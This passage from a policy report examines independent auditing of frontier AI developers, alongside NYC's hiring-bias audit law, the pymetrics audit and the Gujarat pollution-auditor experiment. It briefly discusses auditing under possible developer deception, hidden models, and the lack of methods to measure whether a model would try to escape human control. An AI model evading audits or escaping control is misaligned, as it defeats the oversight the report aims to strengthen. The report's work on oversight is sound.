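"Embedded" can describe different arrangements, so readers need to know what an evaluator was allowed to do. The Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, covering independence, access and transparency. It is less demanding than the Forum's September letter, which concerns evaluators who work as insiders. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its pilot, and has promised to publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Readers could then tell whether a gap in the report was Transluce's choice or OpenAI's.

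AEF-1 concerns the conditions under which auditors work. The AI Assurance Levels, which Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026, describe how much confidence the resulting audit can justify. The examples in the last column apply the levels to Marlow, the invented developer, and its auditor, Keel.

| Level | What the auditor does | What Keel might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Audits particular systems for a limited time, with limited access, and relies on the developer's word for much of the rest | Nothing in the tested version suggests that Marlow has broken its weapons promise |
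| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the developer's statements and examines the whole company | The models, safeguards and approval records support both promises, provided that Marlow has not carefully hidden something |
| AAL-3 | Moves towards continuous verification, with direct checks on most important claims | Marlow is keeping its promises over time, and serious deception is unlikely |
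| AAL-4 | Verifies continuously with methods meant to withstand determined deception | Marlow is keeping its promises even if it has tried to deceive Keel, with enough certainty to support a treaty between rivals |

Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-2 a realistic near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They want auditors to examine the whole organisation because a model's safety also depends on how well the company protects the weights and how its own staff use the model. The proposed audits cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as unhealthy dependence on chatbots.

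They argue that the top two levels are not yet feasible, for both technical and organisational reasons. An auditor who allows for deception cannot assume that the developer's list of its models is complete. To rule out a secret model, Keel would have to account for what all of Marlow's chips were doing, all the time, without learning trade secrets it had no need to know. The secure enclaves described in the previous section could become part of the solution, but they attest only to what runs inside them, not to what runs on a computer that Marlow has kept out of the scheme. Keel would also need a large permanent staff of experts whom Marlow could not influence.

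The 2026 arrangements seem to fall around the lower two levels. METR's access to Anthropic's unreleased results and private risk report resembles AAL-2, but METR was answering one question and did not audit the whole company. Transluce's six weeks on selected tests are closer to AAL-1. The Hugging Face review is harder to place because it investigated an event rather than checking a claim.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, questions whether anyone is ready to audit these risks. Cotra was one of the three Hugging Face reviewers and writes in a personal capacity. She argues that companies rarely make safety claims precise enough for an outsider to confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. If the science is this immature, the public has to trust the reviewer's intuition when a confidential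 review produces only a short verdict. She would rather see the evidence published, so that other researchers can dispute it and standards can develop. This objection applies most strongly to predictions about future models. Evaluators can already check simpler facts, such as whether a company's monitoring covers all its internal agents or whether a public report matches the private one.

### Working on the host's terms

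An embedded evaluator can lose its place for reasons that no contract mentions. After a harsh report from Keel, Marlow could answer Keel's requests more slowly, narrow the next project, or invite a friendlier evaluator the following year. A ban on retaliation would be hard to enforce because each of these actions has an innocent explanation. METR refuses payment from developers (see the section on auditors' pay), which removes one source of pressure, but it still needs them to grant access.

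Evaluators may also come to see the company's problems as its staff do. They share offices with researchers who are often helpful and sincerely worried about safety, they learn the company's vocabulary, and some may hope to work there later. OpenAI's protocols include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, which should reduce the influence of job prospects but will do less about friendship or habit. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. A repeatable test lets another team check an evaluator's finding, which isn't possible when the finding rests on six months of conversations.

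So far there is evidence that the evaluators depend on the developers, but not that the developers have captured them. The Hugging Face reviewers admitted that concern for future cooperation had affected their drafting, but METR published a disagreement with Anthropic while METR staff were working in Anthropic's offices. Both examples are public because the evaluators insisted on the right to describe the terms they worked under, and the developers agreed.

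Several evaluators at one company can check one another only if their work overlaps. OpenAI has given each of its four evaluators a different subject, which broadens coverage but means that two teams will seldom draw separate conclusions from the same evidence. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access, but have not yet settled the details.

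## Hiring software: the pymetrics audit and New York City's bias audit law

Auditors of hiring software have a numerical benchmark, whereas the evaluators inside OpenAI and Anthropic have few agreed criteria for judging those companies. The benchmark, known as the "four-fifths rule", comes from guidelines that US regulators published in 1978 on how employers select staff. Regulators generally treat a pass rate for one sex or racial group at any selection step as evidence of discrimination if it is less than 80% of the most successful group's rate. The rule is a rule of thumb and not the legal test.

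### The pymetrics audit

In 2020, pymetrics, a start-up that sold software for screening job applicants, paid researchers at Northeastern University to check whether its software followed this rule. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, reports that applicants played 12 games adapted from psychological studies. Some of the employer's best current staff, typically 50 to 100 people, played the same games, and pymetrics trained a model to pick out applicants who played like those staff. It then tested the model on thousands of past players who had stated their sex and race. The company said it never released a model that broke the four-fifths rule in this test.

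The audit cost $104,465, according to Northeastern University's *University-Industry Sponsored Research Agreement*. The researchers considered working for free but worried that this would set a standard few other auditors could afford to meet. They took the money as a grant to the university rather than as personal fees, and say that all of it arrived before they delivered their findings.

The agreement barred pymetrics from editing the report. The company had 30 days to check a draft for trade secrets and start fixing any faults, and the report would mention those fixes. The researchers published the agreement, the budget and a lightly redacted report. They kept their test methods from pymetrics, but the agreement gives one example, training a model on data from white men only, so the company knew roughly what to expect.

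The researchers focused on five questions:

1. Does the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly?
2. Do the models use sex or race as an input?
3. Could faulty or deliberately biased training data get a biased model past the check?
4. Could a careless or malicious employee release a biased model?
5. Do the assumptions pymetrics makes when it cleans its data distort the check?

The researchers received the source code, internal manuals and the working files from seven completed projects, with the full data for one of them. pymetrics selected the seven projects, five of them at random. The researchers also watched an employee build and release a model, to confirm that the company used this code.

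The researchers found that the code applied the rule correctly and that the models did not use sex or race. They tried to corrupt the training data but could not get a biased model past the check. An employee could in theory have skipped the check, because no software prevented it, but each model needed a checklist of over 100 questions and a second employee's review. Some groups had more missing game data than others, but the way pymetrics filled the gaps made little difference to the result. The researchers concluded that pymetrics had passed, though they could not directly establish whether the past players resembled the people who would apply for a given job.

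pymetrics had a say in what the audit covered. The researchers agreed beforehand not to question the four-fifths rule or the categories of race and sex, and not to test combinations such as Black women. pymetrics was interested in such combinations, but choosing a less accurate model to meet a standard that regulators had not set could have led to legal disputes. The researchers also did not examine whether the games predict how well somebody does a job, which they felt unqualified to judge as computer scientists. An applicant who lost a job over a game might care about that most. A tool that picked people at random would normally pass the four-fifths rule.

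The researchers defend their approach by pointing out that regulators devised the rule and the categories, and that they could check the company's documented claims objectively. This justifies the narrow conclusion, but a customer who heard only that pymetrics had "passed" could easily think the audit had established more than it did. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, although the paper states that they did not write or alter the audit's methods or results.

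### What Local Law 144 requires

In July 2023, New York City became the first jurisdiction in the world to enforce compulsory bias audits of commercial algorithms. Under the City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021), an employer may not use an automated tool to screen job applicants or staff seeking promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year.

The law covers tools that use machine learning or similar methods to produce a simple output, such as a score or a ranking, and that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), defines that phrase narrowly. A tool meets the definition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. For example, the law would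 apply to a hospital group that gave a tool's score a weight of 40%, an interview 35% and experience 25%. If the group swapped the weights of the score and the interview, the law would no longer apply, although the tool might still reject many of the same people.

Under the law, an auditor is not independent if it helped develop, distribute or use the tool, or if it has an employment relationship with, or a financial interest in, the employer or vendor. An audit fee evidently does not count as a financial interest, because the law leaves employers to find their own auditor. The vendor can also commission the audit, and several employers can share it. A later section looks at evidence that payment changes what auditors report.

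Nobody has to approve the auditor. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide to the law, confirms that the department keeps no list of approved auditors. A public comment on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* had asked the city to regulate auditors as well, and Illinois and California have since moved towards doing so through registration.

Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit on its website, with the date, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, their selection rates and the resulting ratios. It must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days in advance. It does not have to do anything about a bad result, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

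### The impact ratio

The compulsory figure is the impact ratio, which compares each group's selection rate with that of the most selected group. Suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job and the tool selects 400 men and 280 women:

impact ratio for women = 28% / 40% = 0.70

This ratio is below the four-fifths threshold of 0.80, which the tool would have reached by selecting 320 women. If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor calculates the ratio from the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. Auditors have to calculate the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined.

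The ratio does not measure whether the tool picks good workers, and the law doesn't require auditors to test for bias against older or disabled applicants. The ratio is also unreliable for small groups. In one of the department's examples, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, and their impact ratio is 0.79. Selecting one more woman would raise it to 0.90. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which avoids misleading ratios, but the smallest groups may then get no ratio.

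Missing data can hide a disparity. Suppose a tool selects 500 of 1,000 men and 450 of 1,000 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.90. If another 300 women did not state their sex and the tool selected 60 of them, the true ratio is 0.78. The law requires auditors to report how many people they left out for this reason, but not to estimate how much including them could change the ratio.

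Combining employers' data can also hide bias. If one employer's model selects 50% of men and 30% of women, and another's does the reverse with equal numbers of applicants, the combined ratio is 1.00, but each employer's own ratio is 0.60. Comparing how often men and women score above the median can hide bias too. An employer that interviews only the top 5% could fill nearly every interview place with men even if men and women were equally likely to score above the median.

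### The pymetrics games under the new law

By 2023, pymetrics belonged to Harver, and employers in New York needed an audit of the games under Local Law 144. *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023) describes an audit by the specialist firm BABL AI that differed a good deal from the university's. pymetrics calculated the ratios itself, and BABL AI checked the work against criteria it had written to match the law. BABL AI inspected documents and data samples, interviewed staff and watched some of the analysis. It gave a pass on every criterion, with reasonable assurance that the company's statements contained no material errors.

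BABL AI noted that there were no generally accepted standards for auditing algorithms. Its lead auditors held a certificate in New York bias audits from ForHumanity, a private body, but the law did not require one.

Every group large enough to count had an impact ratio above 0.80. Black applicants had the lowest ratio by race, 0.915, and Asian women had the lowest by race and sex combined, 0.871. But pymetrics builds a different model for each employer and role, and these figures combine many employers' models, so they did not show an applicant how any one employer's model behaved. The audit counted anyone with a score of 50 or more as selected, whatever cut-off the employer used. It also left out 200,486 people of unknown sex or race, about three in ten of those the tool had assessed.

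The published tables appear to contain a labelling error. The table by sex lists 197,821 men and 250,692 women, but the table by sex and race adds up to 237,416 men and 186,071 women. The second table can't include more men than the first, because it covers only people who stated both their sex and their race. The selection rates in the two tables agree closely if "male" and "female" are swapped in one of them. The impact ratio is 0.975 either way, but readers can't tell whether it applies to women or to men.

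BABL AI did not determine whether the law covered the tool. Coverage depends on how much weight each employer gives the score, which an auditor working for the vendor may be unable to find out.

### How many employers published an audit

Five months after enforcement began, 155 students posed as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) report that the students found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

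The 95% of employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer with no audit that outsiders can find might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or might have hidden the audit in an obscure part of its website. Outsiders can't distinguish these cases from a violation, a condition Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

Some employers may also have commissioned an audit and not published it. Wright and colleagues calculate a theoretical maximum fine of $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day, while a discrimination case can cost much more. An employer with a bad result could therefore be safer breaking the law than publishing evidence that rejected applicants might use in court. This may help explain why 96% of the impact ratios in the published audits were above 0.80, and it makes those audits a poor guide to how fair hiring software is in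 general.

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for longer and had found 44 reports covering 116 audits by November 2024. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had published one. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, although the law doesn't cover all such software.

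The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection of audits. Some employers and auditors replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, and one report disappeared before the team saved it. When Gerchick and colleagues allowed for applicants of unknown race or sex, they also found that many tools could have violated the four-fifths rule.

### Auditors without the data

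Most employers rent their hiring software, so the vendor holds the code, the training data and often the records of past applicants. The city can regulate employers within its borders but not a software company based elsewhere, and according to the department's guide, the vendor is not responsible for the audit. Wright and colleagues point out that the employer and the auditor it hires usually lack direct access to the vendor's code and data.

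In a 2024 study by Groves and colleagues, which Gerchick and colleagues summarise, audit firms said they had difficulty getting the data they needed. They also worried that the law left so much open to interpretation that bad actors could choose the data that made them look best. For example, an employer may limit the data to certain periods or regions, although the audit summary must state where the data came from.

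If there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor can use "test data" from another source. The department's only requirement for such data is an explanation of where it came from and why the auditor used it. Test data lets an employer get a tool audited before using it, but the result may be a poor guide to how the tool will affect the people who later apply.

The vendor's cooperation made both pymetrics audits possible. An employer could refuse to buy the software without an audit, but a small employer probably has little bargaining power. If the law made vendors responsible for audits where possible, auditors would get better data, though employers would still have to supply records of how they used the scores.

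### Enforcement that waited for complaints

The city relied mainly on job applicants to report violations. The department asks them to give the name and type of the tool, which applicants are unlikely to know if the employer illegally failed to mention it. Applicants also can't see how much weight an employer gives a score.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that the department had received two complaints in two years, and that only three of the Comptroller's 12 test calls about the law reached the right place.

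Besides receiving too few complaints, the department found only one problem when it checked 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17. According to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble spotting violations when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit.

DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department agreed to most of the recommendations. The department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, came from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) told companies to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department, which had gained money and staff in Levine's first ten months. New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) ordered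 a study of how automated tools affect employees.

More inspectors could catch employers that openly use a covered tool and post nothing. To challenge an employer's claim that its tool falls outside the law, inspectors would have to examine how the employer's recruiters make decisions.

### The case for a narrow metric

A broader audit would have forced the city to settle questions on which experts disagree, such as how to prove that a game predicts success in a job. New York instead chose a calculation that an auditor can do on a spreadsheet, using a definition that employers already knew. It also required the counts behind each ratio, so outsiders can check the arithmetic. Without those counts, they could not have seen the apparent labelling error in the pymetrics tables.

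Every audit had to report the same basic figures, so Gerchick and colleagues could combine 116 audits in one public dataset. Nobody could combine the outside tests of GPT-6 Astra this way, because each tester measured something different. Despite their criticism, Wright and colleagues credit the law with creating work for auditors and making more information about hiring tools public.

The low number of published audits probably has more to do with the narrow definition of a covered tool, weak enforcement and the legal risk of publishing than with the simple metric. The city could fix much of this while keeping the ratio. Gerchick and colleagues recommend collecting audits in one place, standardizing their format and preserving old reports. A stricter law could also require auditors to show how far applicants of unknown race or sex might change the result, and to calculate the ratio at the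 cut-off each employer uses.

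## Who pays the auditor: an experiment in Gujarat and the rules of AI evaluators

New York City lets an employer choose and pay the auditor of its hiring software, and most audits elsewhere work the same way. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that in every market they knew of, the auditee hires the auditor directly. They ran a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat to test what happens when someone else hires the auditor. The experiment is still some of the best evidence available on other ways of paying auditors, and Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that there was little empirical evidence on the subject.

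### Why a paid auditor may go easy on the client

Keel, the invented auditor, would like Marlow to hire it again. Suppose that Marlow's future contracts are worth $5 million to Keel, and that a critical report would lower the chance of getting them from 90% to 50%. A critical report then costs Keel $2 million on average. Passing Marlow when it deserves to fail also has a cost, because someone may find out. If discovery would cost Keel $20 million in fines and lost clients, but the chance of discovery is only 5%, the expected loss is $1 million. An auditor that cared only about money would go easy on Marlow. More generally, leniency pays when

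*d* × *V* > *q* × *L*

where *d* is the drop in the chance of getting the future work, *V* is the value of that work, *q* is the chance of discovery and *L* is the loss that would follow. If the chance of discovery rose to 20%, the expected loss would be $4 million and honesty would pay.

Marlow can also ask several auditors how they would treat its weapons promise before it hires one, so an auditor gains by becoming known as lenient. A strict auditor may never learn why it lost the work.

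The problem gets worse when an auditor also sells other services. If Keel also advises Marlow on safeguards, a harsh report puts that income at risk too, and Keel may have to audit its own advice. Individual auditors may hope for a better-paid job at Marlow. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that assessors who used to work for an AI company may still own its shares, because staff usually can't sell them for some time.

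None of this requires auditors to be consciously dishonest. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial.

### The Gujarat experiment

A 1996 order of Gujarat's High Court requires plants that could pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. An auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

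The regulator had strict rules for auditors, but the plants chose and paid them. The regulator recertified each audit team every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certificate. Plants reported paying 24,000 rupees (about $480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. At those prices, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

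The study covered all 473 plants that the researchers judged subject to the audit rule in two industrial regions, Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put 233 plants in a treatment group and left the other 240 under the old system as a control group. In 2009 and 2010, they changed four things for the treatment group:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
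2. A central pool of money raised for the study paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew about these "back-checks" but not which plants would get one.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed the same.

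Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also ordered surprise back-checks at a sample of control plants, which showed how unreliable the ordinary audits were. For particles in chimney gases, the control group's auditors reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, but 59% of the back-check readings were above it. The auditors reported 73% of plants as being at 75% to 100% of the limit, but only 19% of the back-check readings fell in that range. Many auditors had apparently made up figures low enough to pass but not low enough to attract attention.

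Across all pollutants, auditors at control plants falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. At treatment plants the figure was 23 percentage points lower, a reduction of about 80%.

Fifteen audit firms worked for both groups in the second year. Within the same firm, readings were still 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the treatment group than at plants in the control group. The improvement therefore came from firms reporting differently when the terms of their work changed, not from better or more scrupulous firms joining the new scheme.

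In a separate survey about six months after the last audit visits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at treatment plants than at control plants. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary. For one common measure of organic pollution in water, it was 203 milligrams per litre against a legal limit of 30, so a reduction of this size would be about 43 milligrams per litre. A few very dirty control plants account for part of the difference, which shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme readings.

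Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Duflo and colleagues explain this by how the regulator punished violations, since truthful audits mainly changed the behaviour of plants that had reason to fear punishment. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

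### Four changes at once

The sample was too small to test each change separately, so nobody knows how much of the improvement came from assigning auditors, checking them or paying them. The researchers also doubt that any of the changes would work well alone. An auditor who was paid more but not back-checked could keep the extra money and still invent the readings. If companies could choose their auditors, those with a reputation for leniency would still win business, even with back-checks. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring pollution.

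In the inequality above, assignment reduces *d* because an auditor no longer loses the client by writing a critical report. Back-checks raise *q*, and better pay raises *L* because an auditor has more to lose if the regulator excludes it.

The evidence about the accuracy bonus is weaker because the bonus began a year after the other changes. When it started, reported pollution at treatment plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to control plants. This suggests the bonus had an effect of its own, although something else could have changed at the same time.

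The control group's results may matter as much for AI as the treatment group's. Long before the experiment, auditors had to be certified, could audit the same plant for only a limited number of consecutive years, and could lose their certificates. Even so, about three in ten of the control group's readings were falsely reported as within the pollution limit. A proposal to accredit and rotate AI auditors without changing anything else would closely resemble the system that failed in Gujarat.

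### From factories to AI developers

The general finding that auditors respond to how they are chosen, paid and checked probably applies to AI, though the size of the effect may differ. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in other industries or countries, or over a longer period in which back-checkers might start colluding with auditors.

Pollution is also easier to check than AI safety. Two laboratories with the same equipment should get similar readings from the same chimney, so a large discrepancy suggests that one of them made a mistake. Two competent teams could honestly disagree about whether Marlow's chatbot would help a novice make a weapon, and an accuracy bonus would then reward agreement with the checker instead of accuracy. Back-checks would work better for simpler facts. A second team could repeat a fifth of Keel's tests on the same version of the chatbot,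 or trace a sample of its releases back to the committee's approvals.

Randomly assigning auditors would also be harder in AI than in Gujarat, which had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time at the specialist bodies that assess frontier AI, and few of those bodies could examine any given risk. Auditors also need time to understand a developer's systems, so changing them every year would waste much of their effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when getting to know a client is expensive.

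The most important difference may be that a plant in the treatment group could not turn away its assigned auditor. An AI developer usually can, even if the evaluator takes no money, so refusing fees removes only part of the pressure that the Gujarat researchers eliminated. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR disclosed that its need for strong working relationships with companies had affected the project's design. For example, it offered them a "silent exit option", which presumably let a company drop out without METR announcing it.

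### Where AI evaluators get their money

METR relies on donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies, although they give it substantial free use of their models. Its supporters include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and Britain's AI Security Institute, and it earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office.

METR has also tightened its rules on donations. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, had earlier written that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies if they were not senior decision-makers and such donations made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses any donation made by, or at the direction of, an employee of a frontier AI company. Its independence makes hiring harder, since Barnes also wrote that fundraising limited recruitment while pay at AI companies was rising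 steeply.

AVERI, which ran the Gemini pilot, also takes API credits but no cash from developers (TBPN Digest, *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute*, 2026). Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* lists offers of credits from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab. By January 2026, AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million for 14 staff and two years of work (Kahn, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026). No donor provides a majority of its funding.

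Unlike METR, AVERI takes gifts from employees of frontier AI companies, though not from executives. Brundage told Kahn that these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. That may well be true, but some presumably also own shares in companies that AVERI might examine. AVERI sees itself mainly as a think tank, not an audit firm, so it has less reason than Keel to worry about repeat business.

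FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety and tests models, limits its dependence on for-profit AI developers by capping income from them at 10% of its annual revenue, according to its *We are committed to transparency*. It charges them market rates where practical, so that charitable donations don't subsidise private companies. FAR.AI has turned down contracts that restricted its right to publish, but it signs non-disclosure agreements, so it often can't comment on its tests of unreleased models.

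The cap means that FAR.AI can afford to lose any developer as a client, but also that donors have to provide most of its money. FAR.AI had more than $30 million in donor commitments in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), but a new audit firm could hardly start with that kind of support.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known series of AI benchmarks, accepts donations from AI companies whose models it scores. It promises that the money does not influence its tests, and all of these donors have agreed to its standard testing policy.

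Other evaluators, such as Apollo Research and Irregular, test models for a living, and large consultancies such as Accenture now do so too. Brundage and colleagues say that assessment organisations generally rely on a mix of philanthropy and payments from frontier developers. To judge an evaluation, readers need to know whether the developer paid for it and what share of the evaluator's income came from that developer. The share matters because a fee of $200,000 would be a tiny part of Accenture's income but could keep a small laboratory open.

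### OpenAI and FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished and very difficult mathematics problems. It did not mention that OpenAI had paid for the work. Epoch AI disclosed the funding on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of the problems. Earlier models had solved no more than 2%.

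Some mathematicians who had written problems for the benchmark did not know about OpenAI's role. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, though Epoch AI held back a set. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train its models on the material it had. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, said that its agreement with OpenAI had prevented earlier disclosure and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for openness.

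There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke its promise or that Epoch AI made the benchmark easier for OpenAI's models. But disclosure is much less useful after the people affected have made their decisions. People who read about o3's score had good reason to want to know that OpenAI had commissioned the test and could see most of the answers. If the mathematicians had known in time, they might have refused to take part or asked for a written promise.

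Epoch AI's *Funders* now lists its work for OpenAI on FrontierMath, including the original development and a 2026 audit of the benchmark's data, as well as model evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI. Epoch AI has committed to disclosing industry sponsorship and agreements that give companies access to data. It says it looks for full editorial independence when choosing partners. It also says it invests some of its money in AI and semiconductor shares as part of a diversified portfolio. These disclosures let readers discount a result if necessary, but they don't remove the conflicts of interest.

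### The effective altruism charge

Donations can create loyalties too. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers, and many of its supporters consider advanced AI a grave danger. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, an Axios article, that critics accuse some evaluators, including people at METR, of being too close both to this movement and to the companies they would police. Some White House officials and AI executives also worry about ties to the companies.

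Curi gives two examples. One of the lead outside reviewers of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation, and an Anthropic employee left to work at METR. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano had joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials add that the research community has always been small, and that people from the leading developers are well suited to evaluating models.

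METR's reply about the timing answers the simplest version of the charge, that a reviewer was investigating an organisation while her husband sat on its board, but it doesn't show when discussions about the appointment began. When METR cannot mitigate a conflict, its policy is to disclose it in the relevant report, which is a sensible rule for cases like this.

The charge about ideology is different, because a donor who fears AI would presumably prefer a severe report to a lenient one. That bias would not explain why an evaluator would go easy on a developer. Funding is concentrated in some cases, though. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a grant-maker with roots in effective altruism, has funded AVERI, FAR.AI and Epoch AI. It has given Epoch AI about $48 million since 2022, roughly 95% of the large donations for which Epoch AI publishes a figure. METR names a broader range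 of supporters. An evaluator that gets most of its money from one donor has a similar problem to one that depends on one developer, even if the donor never asks for a particular result.

### Other ways to choose and pay

The choice of auditor and the source of the money are separate decisions, and the table shows some ways to combine them.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | What could go wrong |
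|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled industry fund | The fund's managers | Developers, by a fixed formula | Developers jointly influence the fund or stop contributing |
| Assignment by a regulator | The regulator, perhaps at random | Developers, through a levy or fixed fee | There are too few good auditors, or the regulator picks badly |
| Government testing | The government | Taxpayers | Politics decides what the public learns or which models the testers see |
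| Payment by an insurer | The insurer | The insurer, which passes the cost on in premiums | The insurer ignores harm that it does not cover |
| Philanthropy | Usually the developer, by agreeing to give access | Donors | The money runs out, or donors' views shape the work |
| Auditee payment with disclosure, rotation and cooling-off periods | The developer | The developer | Auditors still compete to please the client |

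Koivula and Tlaie favour a pooled fund. In their example, each leading AI company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At 2025 levels, that would be about $10 million to $50 million per company, which they compare with the average audit fee paid by large American companies. An independent non-profit would choose and pay the assessors, move them to another developer after a set period, and give them a protected way to report interference.

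They want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, to set up the fund and provide its first money. This would be quicker than waiting for a law, but the founding companies could help decide who counts as qualified. An older precedent for such cooperation is the association that more than 20 entrepreneurs founded to inspect and insure steam boilers after one exploded at a German brewery in 1865. It grew into the TÜV inspection bodies. The boiler owners had good reason to want accurate inspections because an explosion would harm them, whereas a developer bears less of the harm if someone else uses its model for a cyberattack.

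Having a regulator assign auditors would come closest to the Gujarat experiment. Developers could not shop for a lenient auditor, and a levy would let them pay without knowing in advance which auditor would receive the money. The regulator would also have to guarantee access to the models and set fees high enough for thorough work. Otherwise, the audits could cost more than Gujarat's cheap ones and be no more thorough.

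Governments can also test models themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues, so it doesn't need developers' fees. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* includes the argument that US government-sponsored research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, could assess models for Executive Order 14409. The centres' agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't rely on developers' money. But government testers can come under political pressure, as the dispute between Washington and London over early access showed.

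Brundage and colleagues think payment by insurers is promising because an insurer loses money if it misjudges a risk. Insurers are already taking an interest, and one specialist, the AI Underwriting Company, has donated to AVERI. But an insurer whose policy pays out at most $500 million has no direct financial reason to distinguish a $500 million accident from a $50 billion one. Koivula and Tlaie add that AI risks are harder to insure than car accidents because they can be global and affect many customers at once, and that insurers' incentives will depend on clear liability laws.

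Developers could also keep choosing and paying their auditors, but under stricter rules. Brundage and colleagues want compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, standard contract terms that prevent shopping for a favourable auditor, and cooling-off periods for people moving between developers and auditors. California has enacted some conflict-of-interest rules for AI auditors, as a later section explains. Long cooling-off periods would keep qualified people out of an already small field, because many of those who know how a frontier model works learnt it at a developer. Requiring developers to change auditors periodically would help little if the next auditor also wants to seem easy to work with.

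Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any one payment model and call for more research. A combination seems possible, with donors paying for new methods and a levy paying for routine audits.

### The defence of auditee payment and the Enron test

There is a strong practical case for having developers pay for their own audits, because funding then grows with the number of developers that need them. AVERI's $7.5 million and FAR.AI's $30 million are small beside the $1 billion that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest in embedded evaluation over five years. Charging the companies that create a risk is also fairer than charging taxpayers or charities.

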